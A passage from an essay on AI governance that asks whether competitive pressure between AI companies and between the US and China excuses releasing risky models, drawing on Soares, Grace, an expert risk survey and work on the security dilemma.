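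In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) doesn't claim to know whether it can be right to build such a technology more safely than the competition would. But Soares thinks people who take on that responsibility also take on a greater one, to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*". This seems a reasonable condition for any excuse based on pressure, since people who break a promise because of a flood deserve less sympathy if they could have closed the floodgate.

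By these standards, the executives in the grid case have an explanation for their decision but no justification. They had no evidence that the rival's model was more dangerous than their own, and they didn't plan to use their lead for safety. They also have little excuse, because they could have asked the rival to wait or told a regulator what their safety team had found, and they did neither. A company that had tried both and failed would deserve less blame, even if releasing the model was still wrong.

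Experts also seem to think that pressure and responsibility are compatible. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the most severe, with an estimated 16.6 percent chance of causing, within five years, a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Yet across all the risks, the experts placed most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on those who govern it. They also judged that practical safeguards would bring the chance of a catastrophe from competition below 10 percent, so they didn't think the race was beyond anyone's control.

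### Who makes the race?

The excuse is even weaker if the companies helped create the pressure they complain about. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI put commercial growth above safety. They may have made the industry more careful, but they also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and each company can now cite the other as a reason not to stop.

Talk of a race can have a similar effect. A leader who says that a rival will never stop gives that rival a reason to continue. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could be harmful even if no race was under way, because it could discourage cooperation and persuade others to start racing.

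Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that the situation is not clearly an arms race, since "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". The Trojans would have gained nothing by dragging the horse inside faster than a neighboring city could. If a company can't control what it is building, finishing first may be worse for it than finishing second or not at all. In an earlier essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace complained that people worried about AI had shown remarkably little interest in slowing it down.

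Grace's argument applies to any actor that shares her fears, but a company that thinks its model is probably safe still has a reason to hurry. A company that accepted the argument could also reasonably worry that its rival hadn't. The argument does weaken the claim that competition forces the decision, because part of the pressure comes from a belief about what winning is worth, which leaders can examine without waiting for a treaty.

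### Rival states

Competition between countries may leave less choice than competition between companies. A company that stops will lose money, but a government can make the company's rivals stop too, and no authority above governments can do the same for them. If the United States held back and China didn't, Americans might lose far more than market share. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument in September 2026: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

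Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this as a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself frightens the other. AI makes the dilemma worse because capabilities are harder for inspectors to count than missiles, so each side may fear that the other is about to pull ahead. But Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Bessent's argument rests on a mistake about China, and acting on it could push China into racing. They warn that the United States might lose such a race, and that winning would not protect it from the other two dangers they identify, which are war and both countries losing control of the AI.

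Their view of China is a judgment about intentions, which can change quickly, so an American official can't safely assume it will stay correct. But even when governments can't trust a rival, they can regulate their own companies, restrict exports, negotiate and develop ways to verify an agreement, and no single lab can do all of this.

Whether a race forces the decision also depends on how much a safety measure would slow a country down. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, which paraphrases an earlier essay by Alexander, the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. Alexander thought chip export decisions mattered far more and could move the American advantage anywhere from 1.7-fold to 30-fold. On those figures, fear of China is a poor reason to oppose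 safety tests but a better reason to oppose a long unilateral pause, which could use up the whole lead.
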